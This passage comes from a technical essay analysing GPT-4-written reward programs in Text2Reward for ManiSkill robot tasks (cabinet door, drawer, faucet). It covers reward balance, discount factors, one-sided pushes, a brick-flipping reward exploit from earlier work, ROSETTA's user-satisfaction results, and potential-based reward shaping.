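| 1 radian | 0.00009 | −0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 radians | 0.013 | −0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 radians | 0.24 | −0.14 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Turning the handle from 1.5 radians to 1 radian short of the target raises the reward by 0.35 per step under the zero-shot program, but by less than 0.0001 under the few-shot program, even with a perfect grip. The few-shot program's penalty on the robot's actions, meanwhile, can reach 0.7. The expert's program uses a coefficient of 2 inside the tanh, where the few-shot program uses 5. It also triples the result and adds a separate term that rewards rotation at every step.

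Xie and colleagues attribute the few-shot program's weaker result on this task to the grasp the task requires. The copied constant of 5 may also contribute. With that constant, a robot that had learned to grip the handle would still get almost no reward for starting to turn it, unless the target was already close. Nobody has trained a policy with only the constant changed or only the gate removed, so the published results don't show how much each matters.

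### Similar sentences, different movements

The system chooses an example by comparing instructions, which contain little information about contacts or units. *Learning Category-Level Generalizable Object Manipulation Policy via Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2022) begins its descriptions of *ManiSkill*'s chair and bucket tasks with the same words, "a dual-arm robot is required to", although one task is to push a chair along the floor and the other is to lift a bucket onto a platform. If the bucket reward was the example for Push Chair, the similar wording led to a useful example, but partly by luck.

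The door is more puzzling because its program follows the chair reward, even though the task is more like the tap's. Doors and taps both turn on a hinge, and both instructions end with the condition that the task is finished when the part's "qpos" (its joint position) is larger than its target. Of the 19 different words in the door's instruction, 11 also appear in the tap's and only 7 in the chair's.

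The embedding model may have given more weight to the words "mobile robot", which the door and chair instructions share. Or the system may have searched separate pools for fixed and mobile robots. That would fit the likely matches, which all stay within one type of robot, and it would be practical because programs for the mobile robots call a function that is missing from the published outline for the fixed arm. Either way, the door program probably had a less relevant example than the benchmark could have supplied.

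### What other research says about examples

Most research on examples in prompts is about answering questions or writing ordinary code, not rewards. Early work suggested that models take more from an example than its correct content. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, this barely reduced accuracy across twelve models, including GPT-3. The examples helped by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

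This fits the idea that Text2Reward's examples mainly taught GPT-4 to write rewards in stages. But a wrong constant in an example is more dangerous than a wrong label. A model shown wrong labels in a classification task can still draw on what it knows about the right answer, while any number GPT-4 copies into a reward program is used directly in training.

Text2Reward's way of choosing examples has also worked well elsewhere. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2022), Liu, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the examples whose embeddings were closest to the new question. On one set of factual questions, this raised the score by 45.5% over randomly chosen examples. Questions with similar wording are often about related facts, so the method suits factual questions better than robot tasks.

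An example that closely resembles the new task can mislead the model. *Z-ICL* (2023) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the answer from an example whose input is very similar to the new one. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) compared kinds of material that can be added to a prompt when a model writes code for an existing project. Surrounding code and information about the available functions both helped, but similar code from elsewhere often made the results worse, by up to 15%. In Text2Reward, the outline of the environment is the kind of material that helped, and the example program is closer to the kind that did harm.

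Newer models may also need examples less. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, warns that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance and recommends describing the problem and the output format directly. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models such as Qwen2.5 did no better at mathematical reasoning with worked examples than with a plain instruction to think step by step. The examples mainly affected the format of the answers.

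If that carries over to rewards, a current model should be able to write a staged program from written advice alone, as Xie and colleagues expected, and an irrelevant example would mostly add risk. But a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a reward program's success also depends on how a particular robot and learning algorithm respond to it. An example from the same task can still supply that information. The good programs in ICPL came from the same task, so their contacts, stages and units were right from the start.

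## Why does learning fail when the reward leaves out the object's movement?

On Open Cabinet Door, policies trained with the few-shot reward did worse than those trained with the zero-shot reward. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the few-shot reward leaving out the change in the door's position. That omission would be serious, because a robot may never learn to open a door if its reward doesn't depend on the door's movement. But the few-shot program in their appendix does measure the door's position, so their explanation needs checking against the code.

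### How a flat reward stops learning

A reward might have only two terms, one that grows as the gripper approaches the handle and one that adds 5 per step once the door is past its target. Early in training, movements that happen to bring the gripper closer earn more, so the algorithm makes them more likely, and the gripper soon reaches the handle. The robot then has to pull the door through more than a radian, but the reward doesn't change until the door passes its target. A pull that opens the door by 0.02 radians, or about one degree, earns the same as no pull.

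Small pulls can even lower the reward, because a gripper that pulls may also slip a little further from the handle, which reduces the approach term. The algorithm compares attempts by their returns, so it favours holding the gripper still. As the policy settles on this, its actions usually become less varied, and a full pull becomes even less likely. SAC slows this process by rewarding varied behaviour, but that reward doesn't depend on whether a variation brings the door closer to opening.

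By a rough estimate, random actions alone would open the door about once in a million attempts. This assumes that the door can swing 90 degrees, which puts the target at 1.41 radians (90% of the range). It also assumes that the gripper never loses the handle and that each action moves the door 0.02 radians outward or inward with equal probability. Over an episode of 200 steps, the door would typically drift by 0.02 × √200, or about 0.28 radians, which is a fifth of the distance to the target.

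The estimate depends heavily on how far each action moves the door. If each action moves it 0.04 radians instead of 0.02, the chance of success rises to about one in 40. A real gripper would often let go, which lowers the chance, but a half-trained policy may also pull the same way for several steps in a row, which raises it. Learning is therefore still possible with a flat reward, but it depends on luck and on details of the robot unrelated to the reward program.

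The policy may learn little even if it reaches the target by luck. At 0.02 radians per step, the shortest route from the closed door to the target takes 71 steps. A bonus of 5 per step that starts 71 steps from now is worth about 2.6 at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 0.0003 at 0.85. At 0.85, the bonus is too distant to affect what the robot does when it first takes hold of the handle.

A term for the door's position removes the problem, because even the first degree of opening then earns more than a closed door.

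### What the door program contains

Let $d$ be the average distance in metres from the gripper's two fingers to the handle, $q$ the door's joint position in radians, and $q^*$ its target. Apart from a negligible penalty on the robot's actions, the few-shot program returns

$$r = -d - \ln(d + 0.00001) - 10 + s$$

with the logarithm limited as in the expert Push Chair reward, the likely source of these terms. The last part, $s$, is 5 if the door is past its target and $2(q - q^*)$ if it isn't. With the door closed and a target of 1.41, $s$ is −2.8. It rises steadily to 0 as the door opens, then jumps to 5. A comment beside the term even describes it as encouragement to keep moving the door.

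This isn't the reward that the explanation describes. There are several ways to reconcile the two, none of them entirely convincing.

"Positional change" could mean speed, the movement from one step to the next. The expert reward has a speed term. Once the gripper is at the handle, this term adds 0.25 for a door at rest and 1.5 for a door opening at 0.5 radians per second, so any pull immediately earns the robot more reward. Neither the few-shot nor the zero-shot program rewards speed, so a missing speed term can't explain why zero-shot did better.

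Alternatively, Xie and colleagues may have compared the door program with the few-shot program for the drawer. The drawer program has a variable called "qpos_change", with the comment "Encourage qpos change". Despite its name, the variable is the joint's position minus its target. The door program uses the same quantity but has no variable of that name, so someone looking for the name would conclude that the term is missing. The drawer program multiplies the quantity by 0.1 and the door program by 2. The only structural difference is that the door program replaces the term with a fixed bonus once the door is past its target, when the robot no longer needs encouragement to pull.

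The appendix may also show a different program from the one Xie and colleagues analysed. GPT-4 can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt, and they call the printed programs samples. A mismatch between comments gives this idea some support. The door program passes the gripper's coordinates straight to a routine that accepts only a plain list of points, and a comment describes the coordinates as two points. Comments in the drawer program and the expert reward describe them as two sets of ten points. If those comments are right, the door program would crash, and the system's execution check would have sent it back for correction. But it is more likely that the environment had one function for two points and another for twenty, and that the appendix gives both the same name.

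The paper's history doesn't settle the matter. The first version, from September 2023, has neither the explanation nor the door programs. Its appendix includes programs for Turn Faucet, Push Chair, Pick Cube and Stack Cube, and the section that discusses the door in the later version is about coding errors in this one. Xie and colleagues released their code on 9 October 2023, before the revision that added the door programs. They state in the repository's README that the zero-shot and few-shot scripts use the rewards from their experiments, so comparing the few-shot door file with the revised appendix would show whether the printed program is the one they trained on.

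Finally, the explanation may be loosely worded. The position term may be there but have so little influence that the policy learns as if it were missing. This can be partly checked with arithmetic.

### A term can be present and still be too weak

The logarithm in the few-shot program rewards precision very heavily. The reward rises by about 2.3 each time the gripper's distance to the handle shrinks by a factor of ten, so moving from 10 cm away to 1 cm adds as much as moving from 1 cm to 1 mm. The table shows the result for a door with a target of 1.41 radians.

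| Gripper's distance from the handle | Door | Closeness terms | Other terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Closed | −1.0 | −12.8 | −13.8 |
| 1 cm | Closed | 4.6 | −12.8 | −8.2 |
| 1 mm | Closed | 6.9 | −12.8 | −5.9 |
| 1 cm | Open by 1 radian | 4.6 | −10.8 | −6.2 |
| 1 cm | Past the target | 4.6 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 mm | Past the target | 6.9 | −5.0 | 1.9 |

Moving the gripper from 1 cm to 1 mm away from the handle adds as much reward per step as turning the door by 1.15 radians (66 degrees). So a robot that holds its gripper 1 mm from the handle of a closed door earns more reward per step than one that has opened the door by 1 radian but has its gripper 1 cm from the handle.

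The robot learns from one small movement at a time, and at that scale the imbalance is worse. A pull of 0.02 radians adds 0.04 to the reward. If the gripper shifts from 1 mm to 2 mm from the handle during the pull, the reward falls by 0.69, which is 17 times as much. The benefit of the pull lasts as long as the door stays open, but the algorithm has to detect it among much larger changes caused by tiny movements of the gripper. The simulator also represents the handle's surface as a finite set of points, so at a millimetre the logarithmic reward depends partly on whether a finger happens to be next to one of them.

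The other two programs have a different balance:

| Change | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves from 1 cm to 1 mm from the handle | +0.004 | +2.3 | +0.02, plus up to 1.5 for a proper grip |
| Door opens from closed to its target | +0.57 | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Door speeds up from rest to 0.5 radians per second | Depends on the meaning of "static" | 0 | +1.25 |
| Door passes its target and is at rest | 0 | +5 | +4.25 |

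In the zero-shot program, opening the door is worth over 150 times as much as the last 9 mm of the approach. In the few-shot program the two are nearly equal. The expert's position term is no larger than the zero-shot program's, but the speed term makes up for it by rewarding a pull in the same step. Speed terms have a weakness of their own. This one gives nothing for a door that closes faster than 0.1 radians per second, but takes nothing away either. A robot that swung the door out and back at 0.5 radians per second would average 0.75 per step, three times what it gets for a door at rest. (Potential-based shaping, which rewards only the net change in a measure of progress, rules out gains of this kind.)

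ManiSkill's newer reward for doors and drawers has a simpler way to keep the reward for approaching from competing with the reward for pulling. Once the joint has moved 0.1% of the way to its target, a reward of 2 replaces the reaching term, which is worth at most 1. According to a comment in the code, the reaching reward is no longer needed once the joint opens "even a tiny bit". The first visible movement therefore adds at least 1 to the reward per step, and a later slip of the gripper doesn't reduce it.

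That design depends on the door moving only when the robot moves it. According to another comment in the same file, cabinets may open by themselves on the first step when the simulation runs on a graphics processor, and may still shift slightly despite a workaround. If a door drifted past the 0.1% mark, the robot would get the full reaching reward even from across the room and would have no incentive to approach the handle.

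### Would a stronger position term have helped?

The arithmetic makes it plausible that the few-shot door program's position term was too weak. The few-shot drawer program gives reason to doubt this, because its position term is much weaker, yet Open Cabinet Drawer is probably one of the two tasks on which few-shot did markedly better than zero-shot. If a drawer slides 40 cm, pulling it to its target of 36 cm adds only 0.036 per step, and almost all the reward for opening comes from a bonus of 8 at the end. This is close to the flat reward that should prevent learning.

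GPT-4's mistake of averaging the distance over the whole handle in the drawer program may help to explain this. With the gripper centred on a 20 cm handle, moving from 1 cm to 1 mm away adds about 0.04 to the reward, compared with 2.3 in the door program. The drawer program therefore hardly rewards pulling, but it hardly penalises a slip either. In the door program, a slip of a few millimetres can cancel the gain from a long pull. If so, the door program's problem was that its reward for closeness was too large, not that its position term was missing or weak.

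The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the reward. A drawer moves in a straight line, so a mobile robot can open it by gripping the handle and driving backwards. A door handle moves along an arc and turns as it moves, so a gripper that keeps the same angle tends to lose the handle. The robot may therefore open a drawer by chance much more often than a door. Xie and colleagues don't report a run in which they changed only the position term or only the logarithm, so their results can't separate these explanations.

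The choice of learning algorithm matters too, because the study used a different discount factor with each. Suppose the robot can open the door in 20 steps, but its gripper is 1 cm from the handle during the pull, instead of 1 mm, and returns to 1 mm afterwards. At the discount factor used with SAC, 0.95, this earns about 41 more than keeping the gripper still at the closed door. At the one used with PPO, 0.85, it earns about 8 less, because the bonus comes after the loss and is discounted more heavily. Xie and colleagues list settings for both algorithms on ManiSkill2 but don't say which tasks each was used for. With SAC, opening the door clearly earns more under the few-shot reward, so any failure would come from not discovering the movement. With PPO, a slow pull might earn less than staying still, even if the robot discovered it.

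### The zero-shot program and the meaning of "static"

If the few-shot program failed because of its balance, the zero-shot program should show what a better balance looks like. In part it does. It returns

$$r = -0.4\,d + 0.4\,(q - q^*) - 0.2\,\lVert a \rVert + b$$

where $d$ is now the distance from the nearest gripper point to the handle, $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the robot's action, and $b$ is 1 if the handle is static and 0 otherwise. The position term applies at all times, and opening the door matters far more than the last few millimetres of the approach.

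But the bonus for a static handle is larger than everything else the robot can gain by opening the door. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the door is open, so the robot gets it at every step if it leaves the door closed and untouched, and may lose it by moving the door. Opening the door all the way adds only 0.57 per step, and an action of size 1 subtracts 0.2. The zero-shot policy did open the door, although someone who read both programs before training might well have predicted that it would leave the door shut and that the few-shot policy would open it.

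Whether the bonus is a trap depends on "check_static", a function that the reward program calls but doesn't define. Xie and colleagues' published prompt describes it only as indicating whether an object is static, without giving the speed below which an object counts as static. The prompt also lists the function only for loose objects such as cubes, not for moving parts such as handles, which is another sign that the cabinet tasks had a different prompt. GPT-4 probably wrote the largest term in its reward without knowing what would trigger it.

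If "static" means no movement at all, the robot loses 1 point of reward at every step of a pull. If the function uses the expert reward's limits of 0.1 metres per second and 1 radian per second, a door can count as static while it is opening. For example, if the simulator measures speed at a point 20 cm from the hinge, the door can swing at 0.5 radians per second without the robot losing the bonus. At 20 steps per second, the door would reach its target after about 57 steps, well within an episode.

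The table compares the return from opening the door with the return from leaving it closed, with the gripper at the handle in both cases. A positive number means that opening the door gives the higher return. The figures exclude the action penalty.

| Program and movement | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, 20-step pull with the gripper 1 cm from the handle | +41 | −8 |
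| Zero-shot, 20-step pull that loses the static bonus | −6 | −5 |
| Zero-shot, 57-step pull that keeps the static bonus | +3.6 | +0.4 |

The programs' rewards have different scales, so only the signs are comparable between them. Under the strict definition, the zero-shot reward is higher for leaving the door closed unless the robot can open it in about ten steps at a discount factor of 0.95, or three steps at 0.85. Under the loose definition, it is higher for opening the door slowly if the robot's actions are gentle. Actions of size 1 throughout the slow pull would add a penalty of 3.8 at a discount factor of 0.95, slightly more than the gain.

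The loose definition fits the published result better. It would also make the bonus useful, because the success test requires the door to be nearly still at the end, and the few-shot program has no term for bringing it to rest. But this is an inference from the outcome, and the policy might also have learned to fling the door open and then collect the bonus.

The drawer results make prediction harder still, because the same zero-shot program did better than few-shot on the door and probably much worse on the drawer. Part of the difference comes from units. The weight of 0.4 adds 0.57 per step for a door that turns 1.41 radians, but only 0.14 for a drawer that slides 36 cm, while the static bonus is 1 in both cases. This isn't visible in the program's text, because "qpos" is measured in radians in one task and metres in the other.

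Reading a reward program can show which quantities it measures, and the printed door program does include the door's position. Predicting what a robot will learn from the program also requires the units, the definitions of the functions it calls, the discount factor, and some idea of how far a random action moves the object. A quick check would be to run the program on a few recorded movements before training. If a slow pull by a slightly unsteady gripper earns less reward than no pull, the reward needs rebalancing, even though it includes every term on the checklist.

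## When does a one-sided push pass the task reward, and is it a fault?

Turn Faucet is the other task on which zero-shot prompting beat few-shot prompting. After checking the generated code, Xie and colleagues think the zero-shot reward made success easier by "allowing one-sided gripper actions", meaning the robot could push the handle round with one side of its gripper instead of closing both fingers on it. Here the explanation doesn't involve a missing term. The paper doesn't report how often the trained robot pushed or gripped the handle, so the best available evidence is what each reward program would have encouraged.

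### Three rewards for turning a tap

At every step, the zero-shot program subtracts 0.7 for each radian the handle still has to turn, whatever the fingers are doing. Gripping the handle adds 0.2, and gripping it once it has reached its target adds another 0.1. The program also has a penalty on the distance from the handle to the farther of the two fingers. This penalty seems meant to bring both fingers close, but its weight is so small that leaving one finger 8 cm away subtracts only 0.008 per step.

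In the few-shot program, the rotation term counts only while the gripper holds the handle. GPT-4 probably copied this condition from the Pick Cube reward. The expert reward has no grasp term. Its reaching term uses whichever finger is nearer, and turning the handle raises the reward however the robot does it.

The table shows how much each program's reward per step rises. It leaves out small changes in the reaching terms and the penalties on actions.

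| Change | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle turns from 1 to 0.5 radians short of the target, no grip | +0.35 | 0 | +0.61 |
| The same turn with a grip | +0.35 | +0.013 | +0.61 |
| Handle turns from 0.5 radians short to just short of the target, no grip | +0.35 | 0 | +2.28 |
| The same turn with a grip | +0.35 | +0.99 | +2.28 |
| Both fingers close on the handle | +0.2 | +1 | 0 |

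The expert column covers only the main rotation term. Another term adds about 0.2 for each step the handle turns 0.02 radians towards the target and subtracts the same amount if it turns back, so a robot gains almost nothing by wiggling the handle.

These figures partly support Xie and colleagues' explanation. As it requires, a push earns extra reward under the zero-shot and expert rewards and none under the few-shot reward. But the few-shot program's copied constant of 5, which suits metres and not radians, also matters. With this constant, even a robot that grips the handle gains only 0.013 from the same half-radian turn, and deleting the gate alone would let a push gain no more than that.

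Once the turn is complete, the zero-shot program is the one that favours a grip. It gives 0.3 more reward per step for a gripped handle at its target than for a pushed one, so a policy that maximised this reward exactly would finish with a grip. The few-shot program checks for success first and returns 5 if the handle is past its target and the robot is still, with or without a grip. A robot can therefore succeed by pushing under the few-shot program, but it gets no reward on the way, much like with the flat door reward, which is given only at the end.

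The grasp bonus makes a push harder to discover. Suppose the robot has learned to grip the handle but not to turn it, which earns about 2 per step (1 for reaching and 1 for the grip). If it lets go and pushes, it earns 1 per step until the handle passes the target and the arm stops, and 5 per step from then on. At a discount factor of 0.85, switching to the push increases the discounted return only if the push takes eight steps or fewer. At 0.95, the limit is 27 steps. A handle that starts 1 radian short of the target and turns 0.02 radians per step takes 50 steps, which exceeds both limits.

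### Is pushing the handle a fault?

The instruction and the success test require only that the handle turn past its target angle, and a push can do this. A robot trained on the benchmark's own expert reward would learn to push as readily as to grip, so the benchmark's designers probably didn't have only a grip in mind. People also turn on lever taps by pushing with the side of a hand.

*DrS* (2024), a separate method that divides these tasks into stages and learns dense rewards from yes-or-no indicators of each stage, also treats the tap differently from the door. Its stages for the tap are a moving handle and a handle at the target angle, with no grasp. For the cabinet door, it adds a stage in which both fingers press on the handle. The expert reward for the cabinets also requires both fingers, giving credit for opening only while they are within 1 cm of the handle. The difference makes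 mechanical sense because a closed door usually has to be pulled, which is hard to do with one finger, while a tap handle moves just as well if something pushes it from behind.

So on the task as written, the push is a legitimate solution, and the grasp requirement was the mistake.

A user might still object to a one-sided push. Xie and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both work, but they consider the handle preferable because pulling it is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Their remedy is feedback from the user, such as "use the door handles". The original *ManiSkill* accepts a door opened by its side, so a robot can pass the benchmark without doing what this user wants. With a tap, a user might worry that an open gripper will slip off, scratch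 the handle or push it too hard.

Even then, a grasp requirement would be a poor substitute for what the user cares about, because a robot with a firm grip can still twist the handle off. None of the three faucet programs measures force. The few-shot program penalizes actions, according to a comment in the code, to discourage movements that could damage the robot. But the penalty measures the size of the robot's commands, not the load on the tap. The reward or the test has to measure force if that is the user's worry, or where and how the gripper makes contact if the worry is scratches.

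Some newer benchmarks include such conditions in the test. In *ForceBench* (2026), a robot that turns a valve must reach the target angle, let go, move clear and leave the valve stationary, and the test checks all of this together in the final state. For a stove knob, the final angle must be within 3 degrees of a set value, whereas ManiSkill2's faucet task accepts any angle beyond the target. These conditions are stricter about how the robot leaves the object, but like Stack Cube they require an open gripper at the end.

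*CoorDex* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to walk and use their hands, requires contact in its fridge task. To pass, the robot has to open the door to at least 60 degrees and hold it open for 30 control steps. A step counts only if at least one fingertip is pressing with more than 1 newton of force. Because one fingertip is enough, a one-sided push would still pass. The test for another task, picking up a bottle while walking, explicitly requires a grasp.

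Designers can also block an unwanted shortcut by changing the physics instead of adding a term to the reward. *PartManip* (2023), a benchmark of doors, drawers and buttons, applies a slight restoring force to each part so that a robot can't bring it to a successful state by barely touching it. Its contact settings also make it harder to move a part by scratching or rubbing its edge.

All of these researchers had to decide what they wanted before they could rule anything out. Formal definitions of reward hacking likewise compare a reward with a true objective that someone has to supply. The only objective recorded for Turn Faucet is the angle.

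### A door that nobody told to stop

In Open Cabinet Door, the few-shot reward program instead lacked a final stage in which the door comes to rest, which the benchmark requires. Policies trained with this program did worse than the zero-shot ones but still learned faster than those trained with the expert reward. Xie and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the missing stage. Without it, the task was simpler to learn, and the robot finished it "in a slightly different manner".

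Suppose the door is past its target and still swinging at 0.5 radians per second, and the simulator measures its speed 30 cm from the hinge. The expert reward is then 1.4 lower per step than it would be for a door at rest, because it leaves out the stillness bonus of 1 and subtracts a movement penalty of 0.4. The few-shot reward is the same in both cases.

A moving door satisfies the instruction but can fail the success test. According to *DrS*, the original task had the same speed limits as the later ManiSkill code. In this example the door moves at 0.15 metres per second, above the limit of 0.1, so it would fail the test at that moment.

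The test might not reject a moving door for long. If the door can swing 90 degrees, it has only 9 degrees left when it passes its target. At 0.5 radians per second, it covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds, or six simulation steps, and then stops unless it bounces. So the test would reject a door that rebounds or is still swinging when the attempt ends, but probably not one that the robot pulls all the way open. A door that only happened to pause would be less likely to pass the stricter 2021 test.

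The published learning curves also support this. They show task success rates, so if they use the benchmark's own test, the few-shot policy must often have left the door slow enough to pass. The program's steep reward for closeness may have helped, because a gripper can more easily stay within a few millimetres of the handle when the door is still.

If that is right, leaving out the stage did little harm, because the robot met the condition without being rewarded for it. It is less certain that the omission caused the faster learning. The few-shot program also drops the expert's requirement that both fingers be at the handle before opening counts, and the expert's penalty of up to 3 for holding the gripper at the wrong angle. Either could have slowed the expert's policy down.

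The more lenient tests in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* still require stillness in a cabinet task, but a policy can pass a chair task while the chair is rolling. A policy that never learned to stop the chair could therefore pass this test and fail ManiSkill2's.

### A brick that scored without a grasp

The tap and the door are both cases in which the main thing the user asked for did happen. An older example shows what it looks like when it doesn't. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, so they added rewards for the steps before it:

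| Step | What the program measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The program uses the brick's height to detect a grasp, on the assumption that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. In one version of the reward, the program measured that height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to get the grasp reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it. Popov and colleagues don't say which point it was, but a point on the underside, for example, would rise when the brick turned over.

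Flipping the brick is clearly a fault, because the brick is no closer to being stacked and the arm earns reward for a grasp it didn't make. Pushing the tap handle, however, does turn it. In both cases, the reward program doesn't measure how the robot produced the result. This matters for the brick because the grasp was supposed to lead to the next step.

A success rate may not reveal this kind of fault. The study also trained grasping as a separate task, with success defined as a brick more than 3 cm above the table. If a test used the same wrong reference point as the reward, every flip would count as a success. The problem would show up in the full task, because success there requires stacked bricks.

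Popov and colleagues mention two more failures from the same design process. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The robot in Text2Reward's Stack Cube similarly kept hold of its cube. Popov and colleagues describe all three of their failures in a single sentence and show them in a video, but they give no rates, so we know that such failures occur but not how common they are. With the corrected reward and some help from varied starting positions, the final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

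### Measuring success and satisfaction separately

Whether a behaviour that passes the task reward is a fault depends on what the user wanted, so one way to find out is to ask them. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) bases its evaluation on this.

A person watches a video of a simulated robot and writes what should change in their own words, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." One language model, GPT-4o, works out what the request refers to and plans the reward in stages, and another, o1-mini, writes the code. The system produces several versions of the reward and trains up to three of them at a time. The person watches the resulting policies, picks a favourite and makes the next request. The main experiment covered 35 sequences of two to four requests, 116 requests in total.

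For each request in *ROSETTA*, Srivastava and colleagues asked the person whether the new behaviour was more satisfying than the last, had roboticists rate how well the code matched the request, and recorded the success rate. The language model writes the success condition along with the reward, so a high success rate shows only that the robot learned to do what the code specifies. According to the project page, the success rate does not show whether the goal matches the person's preference.

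| Measure | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 80 | 36 |
| Average success rate of the best policy | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Requests with a policy that succeeded more than half the time | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Requests after which the person was more satisfied | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| Roboticists' rating of the match between request and code | 78.1 | 78.6 |

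The average success rate was 87%, and people were more satisfied after 86% of their requests. The long tasks had a lower success rate than the short tasks but higher satisfaction. The long tasks used ready-made movements such as picking and placing, which may have looked better on video than the short tasks' freely learned motions.

The two measures differ more clearly in the choices people made between policies. Only 66% of the chosen policies had the highest success rate of those on offer, and 73% succeeded at least half the time. About 90% of requests produced at least one policy that succeeded at least half the time, so in roughly one case in six people must have passed over such a policy for one that succeeded less often than that.

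Some of that gap is probably noise. A success rate averages many attempts, while the person judges a policy from a video, and a policy that usually fails can look good in one video. The breakdown by request is noisy too. In the short tasks, the success rate fell from 94.4% on the third request of a sequence to 78.1% on the fourth, while the share of people who were more satisfied rose from 80% to 89.5%. With only 20 sequences, that rise amounts to about two answers.

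In some cases, the system largely ignored an oddly worded request and returned the previous reward with minor edits. The robot then succeeded at the old task, so the success rate was high even though the person got nothing they had asked for. This happened more often when Srivastava and colleagues removed the step that interprets the request. Without that step, the satisfaction score on requests that depended on context fell from 80 to 68, although success rates held up well overall.

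In another case, the person wanted the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot next to a bin, instead of picking it up and placing it there. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway. The person chose one that gave the ball a gentle push towards the bin and never got it there, with a success rate of 0. Srivastava and colleagues found several reasons for this:

- The person cared more about the push than about where the ball ended up, which wasn't clear from the wording.
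- The system had set an exact target point, and that point was hard to reach by pushing.
- The reward did penalise an open gripper, but the bonus for success outweighed the penalty.

This is the reverse of the tap case. The user wanted a push, and grasping was the unwanted way to get a passing score. A general rule that grasping is proper and pushing is a trick would therefore not fit both cases.

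Srivastava and colleagues also ran Text2Reward on their requests, with one round of feedback. It did about as well as their own system when people asked for better performance of the same task, but much worse when people changed what the task required, which they did in about 80% of requests. "Use the door handles" changes the requirements if the original success test accepts any open door. A test written before such a request can't measure whether the robot complied.

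Nobody has run this sort of comparison on Turn Faucet, by showing people one robot that grips the handle and another that pushes it. It would show whether users mind the push itself, but not whether the push is too hard, because viewers can't see how much force the gripper applies.

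## Which missing terms change the goal and which only slow learning?

Some terms in a reward program only help the robot learn. If the program gives a bonus for an open door, opening the door is the best policy with or without a term for partial progress, but the robot is less likely to discover this without that term. Other terms define part of what the user wants. If nothing in the program depends on damage to a tap, the best policy may scratch the tap, and more training won't correct it.

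### Rewards that can only guide

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are certain to leave the goal alone. They start from a potential, written $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For a door, it could be the angle by which the door is open. Each time the robot moves from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the program adds

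$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Every policy that was optimal before this addition is still optimal after it, and no new policy becomes optimal.

The proof is a short sum. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts again. If the potential is bounded, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing as the attempt gets longer. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the attempt starts and not on anything the robot does. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

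Real attempts are finite, which leaves a term that depends on the final potential. In Text2Reward this term hardly matters, because after 200 steps at a discount factor of 0.95, or 100 steps at 0.85, it is less than 0.00004 of the final potential. In environments that stop early, for example at success, designers usually set the potential of the final state to zero to remove this term.

By the theorem's converse, any extra reward that isn't of this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. It may still be harmless in a particular environment, but showing this takes knowledge of that environment.

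According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975. The notes also describe an ideal case, in which each state's potential equals the return the best policy would get from that state. The best return in the modified problem is then zero from every state. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because the best action gives an immediate reward of 0 on average and any worse action gives less.

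Dropping a potential-based term therefore never changes which policies are optimal, but it can ruin learning, as when the remaining reward stays flat until a door is fully open. Some potential-based terms also help learning more than others. For example, adding 10 to the potential of every state subtracts 0.5 from the reward at every step when the discount factor is 0.95. The ranking of policies doesn't change, but standing still now earns less, so an algorithm that starts by valuing untried actions at zero will explore more.

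### Paying for a state instead of a change

The printed reward programs don't have this form. They mostly reward the robot at every step it is in a good state. The few-shot tap program, for example, adds 1 at every step the gripper holds the handle. A potential-based version would set $\Phi$ to 1 when the gripper holds the handle and 0 otherwise. The table compares the two versions at a discount factor of 0.95.

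| Moment | Printed grasp bonus | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers close on the handle | +1 | +0.95 |
| Each further step of holding | +1 | −0.05 |
| The fingers let go | 0 | −1 |
| Discounted total for holding on forever | 20 | 0 |

The potential-based version still rewards the robot immediately for grasping the tap, but gradually deducts that reward if the robot does nothing more. The printed bonus keeps accumulating, and together with the reaching term it gives about 2 per step to a robot that holds the tap without turning it.

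Whether that is a problem depends on what happens after success. The table gives the discounted return from the moment the robot reaches each situation, excluding the action penalty.

| Situation under the few-shot tap program | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the handle far from the target | 40 | 13 |
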